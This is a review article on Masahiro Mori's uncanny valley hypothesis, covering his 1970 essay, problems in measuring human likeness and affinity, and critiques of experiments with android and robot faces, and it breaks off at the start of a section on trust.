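# The uncanny valley: tests and critiques of Masahiro Mori's hypothesis

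## What did Mori claim, and what would a test have to show?

The uncanny valley is a hypothesis about how people respond to robots, dolls, puppets and animated characters that resemble human beings. According to the hypothesis, people like such figures more as they become more humanlike, but liking drops sharply when the figures are almost human and recovers when the resemblance is complete. Masahiro Mori (1927–2025), then a professor of robotics at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the idea in *The Uncanny Valley*, a three-page essay published in 1970 in an obscure Japanese journal called *Energy*. He called the drop *bukimi no tani*. The English phrase first appeared in a 1978 book on robots by Jasia Reichardt, as Kageki notes in *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), an interview with Mori.

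Few researchers took notice of Mori's essay until this century, when androids (robots built to look like people) and computer-animated humans became realistic enough for the question to matter. Karl MacDorman, an android researcher, cites a count of 354 papers with empirical studies by 2022 in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (2025). For years most of their authors knew the essay through a translation that MacDorman had made in an hour for his own use, according to Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*. In 2012 MacDorman and the journalist Norri Kageki published a careful replacement, which Mori reviewed and authorised.

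### The essay and its graph

Mori's graph has human likeness on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 100%, and affinity (*shinwakan* in Japanese) on the vertical axis, which extends below zero. Mori places an industrial robot near the origin because it is an arm that stretches and rotates, without face or legs, and people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot has a face, a torso and limbs, and children grow attached to it, so he places it more than halfway up the first hill. A prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins, fingernails and fingerprints looks real at a glance, but someone who shakes it and feels a cold, limp, boneless grip gets a fright. Mori gives the hand a negative value near the bottom of the valley.

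Mori puts the *bunraku* puppet, a figure about a metre tall from traditional Japanese theatre, on the far slope. He concedes that it is less realistic than the prosthetic hand up close, but a theatre audience ignores its size and responds to the movement of its eyes and hands. He puts a healthy person at the top. In *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley*, Lay, Brace and colleagues (2016) read from the curve that affinity starts to fall at about 60 to 65% human likeness and reaches its low point at about 75 to 80%.

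Mori's second graph adds movement, which he says raises the peaks and deepens the valley. In his examples, people see a switched-off industrial robot as a greasy machine but warm to it a little once its gripper moves like a hand. A prosthetic hand becomes more unsettling when it starts to move. He puts a corpse at the bottom of the curve for still figures and a zombie at the bottom of the curve for moving ones. An arrow from the healthy person down to the corpse represents sudden death. He also describes a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face and whose smile turned creepy at half speed.

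Mori advised designers to aim for the curve's first peak, because aiming for the second risks landing in the valley. Eyeglasses don't look like eyeballs but still suit the face, and he thought a stylish artificial hand could similarly do better than a realistic one.

The essay contains no data, and Mori placed each example on the graph by intuition. According to MacDorman, Mori was inspired by the unsettling realism of motorised prosthetic hands and by a lifelong dislike of wax figures. Some of the placements are odd. Lay and colleagues point out that a stuffed animal ranks as more human than a humanoid robot. In the same graph, the stylised mask of an old man from Noh theatre ranks as far more human than the mask of an emaciated ghost, though its features are no more lifelike. MacDorman defends this by suggesting that Mori ranked figures partly by what they represent, and a ghost is less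 human than an old man. That reading of the essay is plausible, but it creates a measurement problem, because the horizontal axis would then partly reflect the dread that belongs on the vertical one.

Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, object that Mori's corpses and zombies horrify people because they are dead, however human they look, while his toys please people partly because they are designed to please. An experiment that used Mori's own examples could therefore reproduce his curve for reasons unrelated to human likeness.

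### Four claims in one curve

Mori's curve combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. Liking rises to a first peak at moderate human likeness. It then falls to a low point (the descent). After that, it rises to the level of real people (the ascent). Movement exaggerates these rises and the fall.

The descent is Mori's most important claim, because the obvious rival to his hypothesis is a steady upward slope, in which people like a figure more the more human it is. A steady slope also puts toy robots above industrial arms and real people above androids, but it rules out people liking one figure less than another that is less human. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, derived from Mori the prediction that people will like recognisable androids less than humans. Both hypotheses make that prediction, so its failure would count against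 both and its success would favour neither. Kätsyri and colleagues therefore separate the general rise from what they call the "uncanny valley proper", in which almost-human figures do worse than figures on either side of them. Testing that takes at least three levels of human likeness.

Testing the movement claim takes a more elaborate experiment than it might seem. To show amplification, an experimenter needs still and moving versions of figures from several parts of the curve, and must find that movement makes the appealing figures more appealing and the eerie ones eerier. Kätsyri and colleagues add that movement can itself be more or less humanlike. The slow smile in Osaka is an example of this, since the robot's face moved at both speeds.

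### Setting human likeness

Experimenters have four main ways of producing figures that range from artificial to human, and each has its own weakness.

Morphs offer the most control, because software blends a robot's face into a human one in equal steps and every image has an exact percentage. But blending leaves double edges where features don't line up, and averaging the colours blurs the picture. Kätsyri and colleagues warn that these flaws are likely to appear in the intermediate images, which are the most heavily processed, so a dip there may show only that people dislike bad pictures. Bartneck and colleagues complain of morphs in which the shoulders of the small robot Qrio fade out, leaving a figure nobody could build. Equal steps in the image also don't look equal, because, as Ho and MacDorman (2017) explain in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, a given physical difference looks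 larger across the boundary between "robot" and "human" than within either category. A 50% morph may not look half human, so viewers have to rate how human it looks.

Photographs of existing robots avoid the flaws that blending introduces and show things people might encounter. But robots differ in expression, colour, pose and workmanship as well as in human likeness. Careful pretesting and a large number of robots at each level of human likeness reduce the effect of these differences but do not remove it. Photographs also cannot reproduce movement or touch, such as a slow smile or a cold handshake.

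An experimenter using computer renderings can change one feature, such as eye size, and hold the rest fixed. But if every figure is computer-made, the range may not extend to a real human being. Characters taken from films and games create other problems, because viewers may already know them or may be reacting to poor lip synchronisation.

Live encounters come closest to what Mori described. Bartneck and colleagues seated 32 Japanese students, one at a time, a metre away from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and from Geminoid HI-1, an android copy of him. Each student met the man, the android in glasses, and the android in a visor with lights that made it look less human. Because the face was the same throughout, handsomeness could not explain a difference between conditions. The researchers considered exposing the android's machinery instead, but it looked like a severe injury. Few laboratories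 can afford even one such android, let alone a graded series. All three conditions in this experiment lie towards the human end of the axis, so none could represent the first peak.

### Measuring affinity

The vertical axis has caused at least as much argument. *Shinwakan* is not a standard Japanese word, and Bartneck and colleagues could not find it in any dictionary. The older translation of Mori's *The Uncanny Valley* used "familiarity", and *No Place for Robots*, a reassessment of the Japanese essay, still gives "familiar feeling valley" as the more literal sense of Mori's opening subheading. After consulting Japanese linguists, Bartneck and colleagues split the word into *shinwa* (being friendly or of similar mind) and *kan* (a sense of something) and settled on "likeability". The 2012 translators chose "affinity".

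In English, as Lay and colleagues note, "familiarity" can mean closeness or merely the absence of novelty. In the second sense, the scale's lowest point is something the viewer has never encountered, so "negative familiarity", where Mori's prosthetic hand would have to go, is meaningless. Familiarity also grows with exposure, so an undertaker would find corpses highly familiar, and a robot could leave the valley without being altered. The negative pole, *bukimi*, is easier to translate, as "eerie". But eeriness is more than a lack of liking, because people can be indifferent to a dull machine without finding it eerie.

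The two main families of questionnaire differ on this point. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) introduced the Godspeed scales. On the likability scale, people give a robot five ratings, each from 1 to 5, between opposites such as unfriendly and friendly or awful and nice. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items moves together, ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, above the customary minimum of 0.7. But a consistent scale may still measure the wrong thing, and the expert review in *Godspeed scale* (2024), from the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for research on people and robots, found no reported test of validity.

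Ho and MacDorman (2010), in *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*, objected that the Godspeed scales for human likeness, animacy and likability correlate strongly with one another, at between 0.67 and 0.89. If raters treat "natural" and "lifelike" as compliments, they will score a robot they like as more human and one they dislike as less human. Plotting likability against human likeness would then pull the points towards a diagonal, which could hide a real valley.

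Their alternative has separate indices for humanness, warmth, attractiveness and eeriness. MacDorman and Entezari (2015) treat warmth as the nearest measurable counterpart of *shinwakan* and interpret high eeriness together with low warmth as the uncanny response. For the 2017 revision, Ho and MacDorman had 1,311 students rate 12 characters (five animations, five robots and two people) on scales from −3 to +3. The revised eeriness index uses word pairs such as plain–weird, dull–freaky and bland–uncanny, and its correlation with humanness was only 0.04.

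That independence came partly from selection, because Ho and MacDorman dropped candidate pairs that correlated with humanness, including ordinary–creepy. This guards against the false diagonal, but it makes the index a poor tool for testing whether eeriness rises or falls with human likeness overall. The index is better suited to finding bends in that relationship. The choice of measure matters because different measures yield effects of different sizes.

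### What counts as a valley

An easier way to study uncanny figures is to collect some that look creepy and ask people how creepy they look. Lay and colleagues call this circular because researchers choose figures that seem to belong in the valley, then treat the ratings as evidence that the valley exists. Lay and colleagues propose five criteria to avoid this.

1. The figures cover at least five levels of human likeness, including a nonhuman and a human endpoint.
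2. The experimenter controls human likeness, or independent ratings measure it.
3. The study defines the emotional response on the vertical axis and measures it with scales grounded in research on emotion.
4. Participants also rate eeriness, so that a dip in liking does not pass for uncanniness by default.
5. The plotted response shows "a single clear dip or deviation from a linear path" between 50 and 100% human likeness.

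An invented example shows why the range matters so much. Suppose that the true average likability of six figures were as follows.

| Human likeness (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 85 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability (invented) | 0 | 20 | 40 | −30 | 10 | 60 |

A researcher who tests only figures from 0 to 50 percent human likeness finds likability scores of 0, 20 and 40, while one who tests only figures from 75 to 100 percent finds −30, 10 and 60. Both would report that people like robots more as the robots become more human, and both would miss the 70-point fall between the two ranges. A study that covers the full range can also miss the fall if it leaves a gap, since the figures at 0, 25, 50 and 100 percent score 0, 20, 40 and 60. Even with all six figures, the best-fitting straight line slopes upward, by about 0.2 points of likability for each percentage point of human likeness.

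A straight-line test is therefore not enough. The usual remedy is to add a curved term to the regression and check whether it is statistically significant, but the fifth criterion is too lenient here because a "deviation from a linear path" need not be a dip. For example, suppose likability L depends on human likeness h, measured from 0 to 100, as L = 1.2h − 0.006h². With enough data, the squared term will be significant. Yet L rises from 0 to 45 at the halfway point and to 60 at full human likeness, slowing along the way but never dipping into a valley.

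A squared term also allows only one turning point, whereas Mori's curve has two, the first peak and the low point. Two turns require at least a cubic, L = a + bh + ch² + dh³, and a cubic turns twice only if c² is greater than 3bd; otherwise it never reverses. Both turns must also fall within the range of the figures tested. Ho and MacDorman report that a cubic accounts for 64% of the variation in average eeriness among their 12 characters, where a straight line accounts for almost none, and the fitted curve looks like Mori's. But a cubic has four adjustable coefficients, which is a lot for 12 points, and a good fit does not test the descent. The direct test is whether figures near the low point score, on average, reliably below both less human figures and real people. An analysis of variance with follow-up comparisons between levels can show this, but a significant second-order correlation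 cannot by itself, although Kätsyri and colleagues accept both.

Lay and colleagues applied their criteria to 33 studies from 2005 to 2016 and found that seven met all five. Four of the criteria concern a study's design and the last concerns its result, so a well-designed study that found no valley could not meet all five. Ten of the 33 studies met the four design criteria. Of those ten, seven showed a deviation, two did not, and one did not report the relevant result.

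## What did the first experiments find?

In 2005, 35 years after Mori's essay, MacDorman complained in *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* that there had been little direct testing of the hypothesis. Over the next decade, a few small studies tried to test it. Nearly all had an android builder among their authors, and their results were mixed.

### Hanson's web surveys

David Hanson's company makes robots with flexible, expressive faces, including one modelled on the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick. In *Upending the Uncanny Valley* (2005), Hanson, Olney and colleagues called Mori's idea a "pernicious" myth and used art as part of their case against it. The sculptor Ron Mueck makes extremely realistic human figures that are much larger or smaller than life. They can be unsettling, but the public seems to respond with awe rather than rejection.

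Hanson and his co-authors then ran two web surveys. In the first, people watched videos of two Hanson robots, Eva and a pirate, making humanlike expressions and gestures. 73% of respondents found both robots appealing and 85% said they looked lively and not dead, even though the robots had obvious flaws, such as a head with no back, mounted on a stick. Nobody said that human-looking robots disturbed them.

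The second survey comes closer to testing Mori's curve. People rated how acceptable they found six images, ranging from cartoonish to realistic. On a scale from −100 to +100, the median scores were +81, +81, +81, +70, +75 and +72. Because none fell below zero, Hanson and colleagues concluded that there is no valley.

This criterion has some basis in Mori's graph, where the curve goes below zero. But a descent need not reach zero, and these medians do fall. The fourth image scores 11 points lower than the third, and the two most realistic images stay 6 to 9 points below the cartoonish ones. These differences could easily be noise, but readers can't tell because the paper gives no sample size and no measure of how much the answers varied. The survey's instruction was also to rank each image as "acceptable or unacceptable", and the median of a two-way choice cannot be 81. Either people answered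 on a finer scale or the numbers are percentages mislabeled as medians.

"Acceptable" is also a weak substitute for Mori's vertical axis, because someone can find a face creepy and still think it acceptable on a robot. The lead author had a commercial interest in the answer.

Hanson and colleagues proposed a "Path of Engagement" in place of the valley. On this theory, people become more sensitive to flaws as a face becomes more realistic, perhaps because a realistic face conveys more information. A face that behaves strangely may then trigger fear, or merely a dreamlike feeling. But a face at any level of realism can be engaging or disturbing, depending on how well it is designed.

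This is more compatible with Mori's hypothesis than it sounds. In Scientific American's *Robot Cartoons--Cute; Robot Humans--Creepy*, MacDorman describes "a narrowing of the range of forms that would still be acceptable" as robots become more human. If that is right, most almost-human designs will fall outside the acceptable range, while most cartoonish designs will fall within it. The average almost-human figure would then be less appealing than the average cartoon, which is the drop Mori described, even though a skilled sculptor could make a more appealing figure than the average. One attractive android therefore refutes the claim that all almost-human figures repel people, but not the claim that they tend to.

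### Morphs and video clips

MacDorman and Hiroshi Ishiguro produced the first experimental result supporting Mori's hypothesis in 2006. *Does the uncanny valley exist?* (Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix, 2013) describes the method. MacDorman and Ishiguro made a 12-level series of morphs running from a mechanical-looking robot through an android to a human being. Participants rated each image for eeriness, familiarity (the older translation of Mori's *shinwakan*) and how mechanical or humanlike it looked. Rated human likeness rose steadily along the series, but familiarity dipped about halfway along, where eeriness peaked.

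That looks like Mori's valley, but Burleigh and colleagues noticed that the images people found eeriest and least familiar had a large black dot in the middle of the forehead. The dot was part of the robot in one of the sequences, and the software carried it over into the blends. It would look like a component on a machine, but on a partly human face it could pass for a bullet hole, a tumour or a third eye. So the dip may reflect a disfigured face and have little to do with human likeness as such. MacDorman and Ishiguro also did not test statistically whether the ratings followed a straight line or a curve, as *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* points out.

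MacDorman's other experiment of 2006 used video clips of real robots instead of blends. According to Indiana University's announcement, *Putting a face on android science by exploring an uncanny valley* (2006), 56 young Indonesian adults watched 14 clips of machines, ranging from a mechanical arm to walking humanoids and full-bodied androids, and one clip of a woman. They rated how mechanical or humanlike, how strange or familiar, and how eerie each one was. This time the ratings showed no single valley at any particular level of human likeness. MacDorman concluded that human likeness is "only one of perhaps many factors" behind these reactions. He and Ishiguro suggested others, including the proportions of the face and body, jerky movement, and badly timed pauses or replies.

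The two experiments have opposite weaknesses. The morphs varied smoothly but had features that no real robot or person has. The clips showed real robots, but in different settings and doing different things, and only some of the robots talked. MacDorman thought these differences added a lot of noise, which could hide a real valley as easily as it could produce a false one. The clips are therefore evidence against a valley strong enough to appear despite these differences, but not against a weaker one.

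In *Is the Uncanny Valley an Uncanny Cliff?* (2007), Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues criticized the use of morphs of robots that nobody could build, and objected that MacDorman had not tested whether his differences were statistically significant. They also accused both MacDorman and Hanson of a "one clock approach", after the proverb that a person with one clock always knows the time and a person with two is never sure. A researcher who asks only one question about familiarity cannot tell how unreliable the answer is.

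### The uncanny cliff

Bartneck's team, which included Ishiguro, showed 58 people at a university in the Kyoto area 18 pictures, three in each of six categories. The categories were toy robots such as Sony's dog Aibo, humanoids such as Honda's Asimo, computer-generated women, female androids, fashion models from *Elle* whose skin the researchers had tinted slightly green, and fashion models whose pictures were unaltered. Participants rated every picture on several seven-point scales for human likeness and for likability.

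The experiment also tested an explanation. Perhaps people who see an obvious machine expect a machine, so its human features come as a pleasant surprise. People who see an android expect a human being, and its mechanical features then remind them of illness or injury. In that case, telling people that an android is a robot should make them like it more. So the researchers asked participants to rate "this human", "this robot" or "this face", with the key word in bold, and changed the word from picture to picture. (They always called the toys and humanoids robots, since nobody would have believed otherwise.)

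The labels made no significant difference. Bartneck and colleagues inferred that androids are uncanny because of how they look, not because people know they are robots. The evidence for that is thin, because one bold word under a photograph may not change what anyone believes about it. They acknowledge this weakness when they suggest that a future study show each participant the same label throughout and ask directly whether they think they are looking at a human or a robot.

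In the web version of the paper, the row labels in the list of average picture ratings by category appear to be swapped: the row for real humans holds the averages for computer-generated faces, the row for androids holds those for real humans, and the row for computer graphics holds those for androids. Averaging the scores of the individual pictures avoids this problem.

| Category | Human likeness (average) | Likability (average) | Likability of each picture |
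|---|---|---|---|
| Toy robots | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.01, 5.21, 5.27 |
| Humanoids | 2.7 | 5.0 | 4.59, 4.96, 5.40 |
| Computer-generated women | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.27, 3.63, 3.95 |
| Androids | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.84, 4.05, 4.79 |
| Green-tinted women | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.47, 3.98, 4.35 |
| Real women | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.87, 3.20, 5.00 |

People liked the toys and humanoids best, preferring them even to real women. Bartneck and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the valley with a cliff, in which liking drops once figures look human and never returns to its earlier level. They acknowledged a small upward trend at the human end but thought the drop mattered more, and concluded that building highly humanlike androids was unwise.

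The drop is fairly solid within this set of pictures: ten of the twelve human-looking faces scored below all six obvious robots. Its cause is less clear, because companies design toys and humanoids to charm people, whereas fashion photographers don't aim to make models look kind or friendly, the qualities the likability scale measures. Only one picture, a computer-generated face, scored between 2.84 and 3.95 for human likeness, so the shape of the curve between obvious robots and human-looking faces is mostly guesswork.

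The claim that liking never recovers is much weaker, because it depends on three photographs of human models. Participants rated two of the models as almost equally human (5.48 and 5.19), but the first scored 5.00 for likability and the second 2.87. That gap is wider than the one between the best-liked and least-liked categories, which is about 1.5 points. If all three models had scored like the first, real humans would have matched the humanoids and the experiment would have produced a valley, whereas three models like the second would have made the cliff even steeper.

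The comparison of androids with real women shows how easily this can mislead. On average, people liked the androids half a point more, and the team's follow-up test gave a p-value of .002. But the test treated the 1,044 ratings (58 people times 18 pictures) as if each had come from a different person. Getting more people to rate the same six pictures also cannot show whether a different android and a different model would produce the same result. Without the best-liked picture in each category, the average rating is about 3.9 for the androids and about 3.0 for the women. Without the least-liked picture, the averages are 4.4 and 4.1. A study of categories needs many members of each category, and later researchers set out to collect them.

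### Meeting an android

Two years later the same four researchers ran the live experiment with Ishiguro, his android copy, and the copy in a visor. The man or android asked each of the 32 students a simple question, such as how old they were or which university they attended, and thanked them for the answer. The questioner also looked around and made small natural movements for half the students, but stared straight ahead for the other half.

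The students rated Ishiguro as significantly more human than either version of the android, but their ratings of the three did not differ significantly for likability (F(2,60) = 0.614, p = .544) or eeriness (p = .257). Movement had no significant overall effect on any measure. Students did rate Ishiguro as less human when he stared straight ahead, but the same stare did not make the android seem less human. This was a weak test of Mori's claim about movement, because even the "limited" android blinked and moved its lips as it spoke. The experiment also in effect compared one android with one man, because the visor did not make the android look less human.

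Bartneck and colleagues wrote that the students liked the androids "just as much as the human original", but the data do not support that. A p-value of .544 means that if people liked all three equally, differences at least this large would turn up by chance more than half the time. The same result is quite likely if people like the android somewhat less. With 32 people who each met every figure, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in liking between two figures extends about 0.36 standard deviations (of the individual differences) to either side of the observed value. Even an observed difference of zero would therefore be compatible with a modest preference for the man. To show equality, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

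The researchers' second analysis shows the danger of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equality. Someone who has already met Ishiguro may judge the android by comparison, so they looked separately at each student's first encounter. Eleven students had met the man first, ten the android and eleven the android in its visor. Likability did not differ significantly between these groups, but neither did rated human likeness (p = .568). By the reasoning that made the android as likable as Ishiguro, it would also be as human as Ishiguro. The groups were too small to rule out a large difference. With ten or eleven people in each, the confidence interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations either way, and psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large.

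Bartneck and colleagues themselves suggested another explanation, that the students judged people and robots by different standards. The questionnaire asked them to evaluate "this person" or "this robot", and a student might give both a 5 while meaning that one was nice for a robot and the other nice for a professor. If so, the ratings cannot show whether people like androids as much as they like humans.

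In the paper's most quoted criticism, Bartneck and colleagues suspected that Mori's idea is popular because it offers developers an "explanatory escape route". When audiences dislike a realistic character, its makers can blame the uncanny valley, which puts the problem in the viewers' minds, instead of asking whether the character behaves badly or is poorly made. This is a fair warning against explaining every failure by the valley, but it isn't evidence that the valley doesn't exist, since designers can use a true generalisation as a lazy excuse. The team nonetheless concluded that the hypothesis should no longer hold back the development of realistic androids, which it had advised against building in 2007.

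### Does the eeriness wear off?

All these experiments measured first impressions or something close to them. If people get used to androids, the valley might matter little in practice. There was already a hint of this at the Ars Electronica festival, where most visitors who talked to an android reported no uncanny feeling in interviews afterwards. Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, including Bartneck and Ishiguro, tested the idea with ratings in *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (2015).

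The researchers analysed data from 58 Japanese students. Each student met one robot three times, either Geminoid HI-2, a newer android copy of a real man, or Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and hands. The first meeting was small talk. In the other two, the robot interviewed the student for a job. With some students it was friendly and nodded along, and with others it shook its head or made a Japanese sound that rudely signals a lack of interest. To make sure the android would be uncanny, the researchers gave it a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements. Robovie had the same voice and movements, which suited it better.

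Students found the android eerier on average than the other robot (3.31 against 3.01 on a five-point scale). Eeriness for the two robots together fell by only 0.14 points, from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, and the direct comparison between those meetings missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .08). Złotowski and colleagues took the drop as support for the idea that repeated meetings reduce eeriness. A separate test of how quickly students associated the robot with words like "freaky" showed no change.

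The android's eeriness rating fell over three meetings to the level Robovie's had been at after one, but Robovie's rating also fell, so the gap stayed about the same. The students may have been getting used to talking to robots in general, or to filling in the same questionnaire repeatedly.

The results for likability were different. After the first meeting, students liked Robovie more than the android (3.90 against 3.34), but a rude interview could remove that advantage. Across the three meetings, the friendly Robovie averaged 4.15 and the unfriendly one 3.26, whereas the android's manners did not significantly affect how much people liked it. Likability and eeriness were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.13), which is a good reason to measure both. A researcher who measured only likability would have concluded that an android's disadvantage depends on how the other robot behaves.

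These results are hard to connect to Mori's horizontal axis, human likeness, though. Students rated the android as barely more human than Robovie (2.47 against 2.17, p = .08), probably because its voice and jerky movements made it seem artificial. The researchers had made the android eerier partly by making it less human. The two robots also differed in other ways, since the android had a stern expression while Robovie had a big, childlike head and a face that could pass for smiling. The whole procedure took about an hour, so the fall of 0.14 points could be the start of a long decline or the full extent of it.

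## Does the valley appear when many robots and many studies are compared?

In the early experiments, researchers tested only a handful of robots and chose them freely. Maya Mathur, a biostatistician, and David Reichling, a physiologist, tried to fix both weaknesses in a study published in 2016, using a fixed rule to collect 80 photographs of real robots' faces. They later enlarged the collection, and other researchers have reused it. Two teams have also pooled the results of dozens of studies in meta-analyses.

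### Eighty faces chosen by rule

According to Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, Mathur and Reichling searched Google Images for "robot face", "interactive robot", "human robot" and "robot". They took the first 80 clear pictures of robots built to interact with people, leaving out toys and copies of famous people such as Einstein. Mathur calls this sample "objectively chosen" in a 2017 conference abstract, *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners*. The method avoids the circularity of picking faces that already look creepy, but it doesn't give a random sample of robots, because a search engine favours popular pictures and a disturbing face may attract more attention than a dull one.

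Online participants rated how mechanical or humanlike each face looked. Another group of 342 people rated how friendly and enjoyable, rather than creepy, interacting with each robot might be. Mathur used separate groups because people who answer both questions may think they are supposed to find a relationship between them.

Likability rose as the faces became less mechanical, then fell well below neutral, and rose again for the most humanlike robots. The curve hardly changed when the researchers used only the 50 faces that showed little emotion, so happy-looking robots did not cause this pattern.

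Mathur and Reichling also composed faces digitally for tighter control. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* describes a series of six faces that differed only in how mechanical or human they looked. Likability dipped in the middle of the series too. This agreement matters because photographs and composed faces have different flaws.

### The curve from 182 faces

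In *Uncanny but not confusing* (2020), Mathur, Reichling and colleagues ran a larger study and registered their methods and analyses in advance. They used 122 robot faces and 60 human ones, all seen from the front with a neutral expression. Every 50-point stretch of the human-likeness scale, which ran from −100 to +100, contained at least 20 faces, so the study could not miss a dip for lack of faces. The 358 participants, whose average age was 21.5, came from six colleges and universities in the United States, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy. They rated the faces' human likeness and likability about two weeks apart.

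The researchers averaged the ratings of each face and fitted a curve through the 182 points. They chose a sixth-degree polynomial using a criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of terms. Such a curve can change direction up to five times, so it did not force the data into Mori's shape. The right-hand column below shows human likeness as a percentage of the scale.

| Point on the fitted curve | Likability (−100 to +100) | Human likeness (−100 to +100) | Human likeness (%) |
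|---|---|---|---|
| First peak | −18.0 | −80.9 | 10 |
| Low point | −67.4 | −23.6 | 38 |
| Final peak | 59.6 | 93.2 | 97 |

Likability falls by 49 points between the first peak and the low point. That is the descent, which the early experiments could not establish.

Mori's first peak is far above zero, but people mildly disliked even the robots at the first peak of this curve. Mathur and colleagues infer that designers who follow Mori's advice and keep their robots plainly mechanical might "severely stunt" the robots' social success. The sample does not justify that conclusion, because the selection rules excluded toys and smiling faces and so removed much of what makes a mechanical robot charming. Bartneck's participants, who saw robots such as Aibo and Asimo, liked the obvious robots best.

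The low point is also less humanlike than Mori proposed. It is at 38% human likeness, among faces that looked more mechanical than human, while Lay and colleagues interpret Mori's as being at about 75 to 80%. Their fifth criterion requires a dip between 50 and 100%, so taken literally it would rule out this valley.

But a face's position on a rating scale depends partly on the other faces in the set. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, showed 207 people 99 of the same robots without any human faces, and the robots looked more human. The first peak moved to about −60 and the low point to about +10, or 55%. The robots were the same, so the low point's percentage means little outside the study that measured it.

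In Yamaguchi's replication, likability still rose after the low point with robots alone, so the ascent does not simply reflect a preference for people. That had been a possible explanation in the 182-face study, where likability averaged 50.5 for the humans and −32.9 for the robots. Each face's average ratings correlated closely with the earlier ones (0.98 for human likeness and 0.88 for likability), which is good evidence that the result does not depend on who does the rating, at least among younger adults. Yamaguchi recruited nobody over 40, because a 2020 study by Tu and colleagues had found no valley in older people. The replication reused faces from the earlier study, so it does not show whether a different set of robots would produce the same result.

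Another set of robots may produce a different curve. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) note in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* that Kim and colleagues found an additional valley in 2020. *Two uncanny valleys*, a later paper by Kim, de Visser and Phillips (2022), re-examines the hypothesis across the full range of real humanlike robots. Mori's graph has only one valley. If there is a second, designers cannot assume that making a robot more humanlike will always increase its appeal until it nears the familiar valley.

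In the 182-face study, Mathur and colleagues had planned to analyse each person's ratings separately, but switched to averages because the relationship between human likeness and likability was much weaker in the individual data. They blame random error in individual ratings of human likeness, which does weaken relationships in this way. The curve is therefore a better guide to average opinion than to how one person will react to one robot.

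The other limitation is that the likability question combined friendliness with creepiness. Its scale ran from "Less friendly; more unpleasant and creepy" to "More friendly and pleasant; less creepy". Someone who found a robot friendly but creepy could not record both judgments, and a robot could score −67 for looking cold and hostile without being eerie. Likability and eeriness were almost unrelated in the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues. The ratings of the 182 faces therefore show a valley in general appeal, but they don't establish how much of it reflects the specific feeling Mori described.

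### Avoidance, quick reactions and bodily responses

Strait (2018), in *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley*, asked about eeriness separately. She used 60 pictures, 15 of people and 15 each of robots with low, moderate and high human likeness. Participants in three studies (18, 60 and 71 people) rated the highly humanlike robots as the eeriest and the humans as the least eerie.

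In the last two studies, participants could also press a key to remove a picture and say why. They removed 47% of the highly humanlike robots because the pictures unnerved them, compared with 26% of the least humanlike robots and 4% of the humans. In the final study, where each participant first did a simple task with a person or with a robot of low or moderate human likeness, the figures were 66%, 37% and 13%.

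The highly humanlike robots did worse than the figures on both sides of them, as the hypothesis requires. But the percentages may be too high. The degrees of freedom in Strait's tests imply that the percentages come from only 42 of the 60 participants and 38 of the 71. If the others never pressed the key, the rates for all participants would be lower. Strait also leaves out the results for moderately humanlike robots, which might have shown a first peak. She concludes that exposure does not reduce the aversion, but nobody in the final study met a highly humanlike robot beforehand.

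People can choose how to answer a question or when to press a key, so Yamaguchi also tried measures that participants would find harder to control. In one experiment, 61 people saw a robot's face for 150 milliseconds, followed by a word such as "happy" or "agony" that they classified as positive or negative. A face that evokes a good feeling should speed up responses to positive words and slow responses to negative ones. Across 50 faces, both speed and errors followed a valley-shaped curve.

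In the other experiment, 54 people classified words in the same way but also responded to robot faces, using the "positive" key in some blocks and the "negative" key in others. Errors again formed a valley, but no curve fitted the speeds. These results are much weaker than those for the ratings. The p-values for the curves that fitted were around .02, and they show only that a curve with an extra bend fits better than one without it. Yamaguchi did not directly test whether the faces at the bottom of the valley differed from those on either side.

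Physiological measurements have given a different result. Cheetham, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Arousal, valence, and the uncanny valley*, made 20 series of morphs, each changing a computer-generated face into a closely matched human one in 13 steps. They recorded a brain wave that grows with emotional arousal and the activity of a muscle used in frowning. Participants called the middle faces human 44% of the time, so these were nearly as ambiguous as possible, but neither measure showed a distinct reaction to them. The brain response was strongest for the artificial faces and weakest for the human ones, and the muscle's activity did not differ significantly between faces. In a second group, average familiarity ratings on a five-point scale rose steadily from 1.9 for artificial faces to 3.0 for middle faces and 3.7 for human ones.

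Mathur and colleagues reply that the range was too narrow. An artificial face with human proportions may already be to the right of the low point, where Mori also predicts a steady rise. This is plausible, and it fits the pattern that Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) found in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*. Morphing studies that found no valley used two faces of the same shape, while those that found one blended people with robots, animals or cartoons. But nobody has shown where Cheetham's artificial faces belong on a full scale, so the reply is a guess. If it is right, it also narrows the hypothesis, which would no longer predict that a realistic computer-generated face becomes creepier as an animator makes it still more realistic.

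### Trust

The valley would matter more if people refused to rely on uncanny robots as well as disliking their looks. Mathur and Reichling tested this in 2016 with an investment game. Participants received imaginary money and decided how much to send to each robot. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the robot would supposedly decide how much to return. Participants expected a real bonus if they did well.

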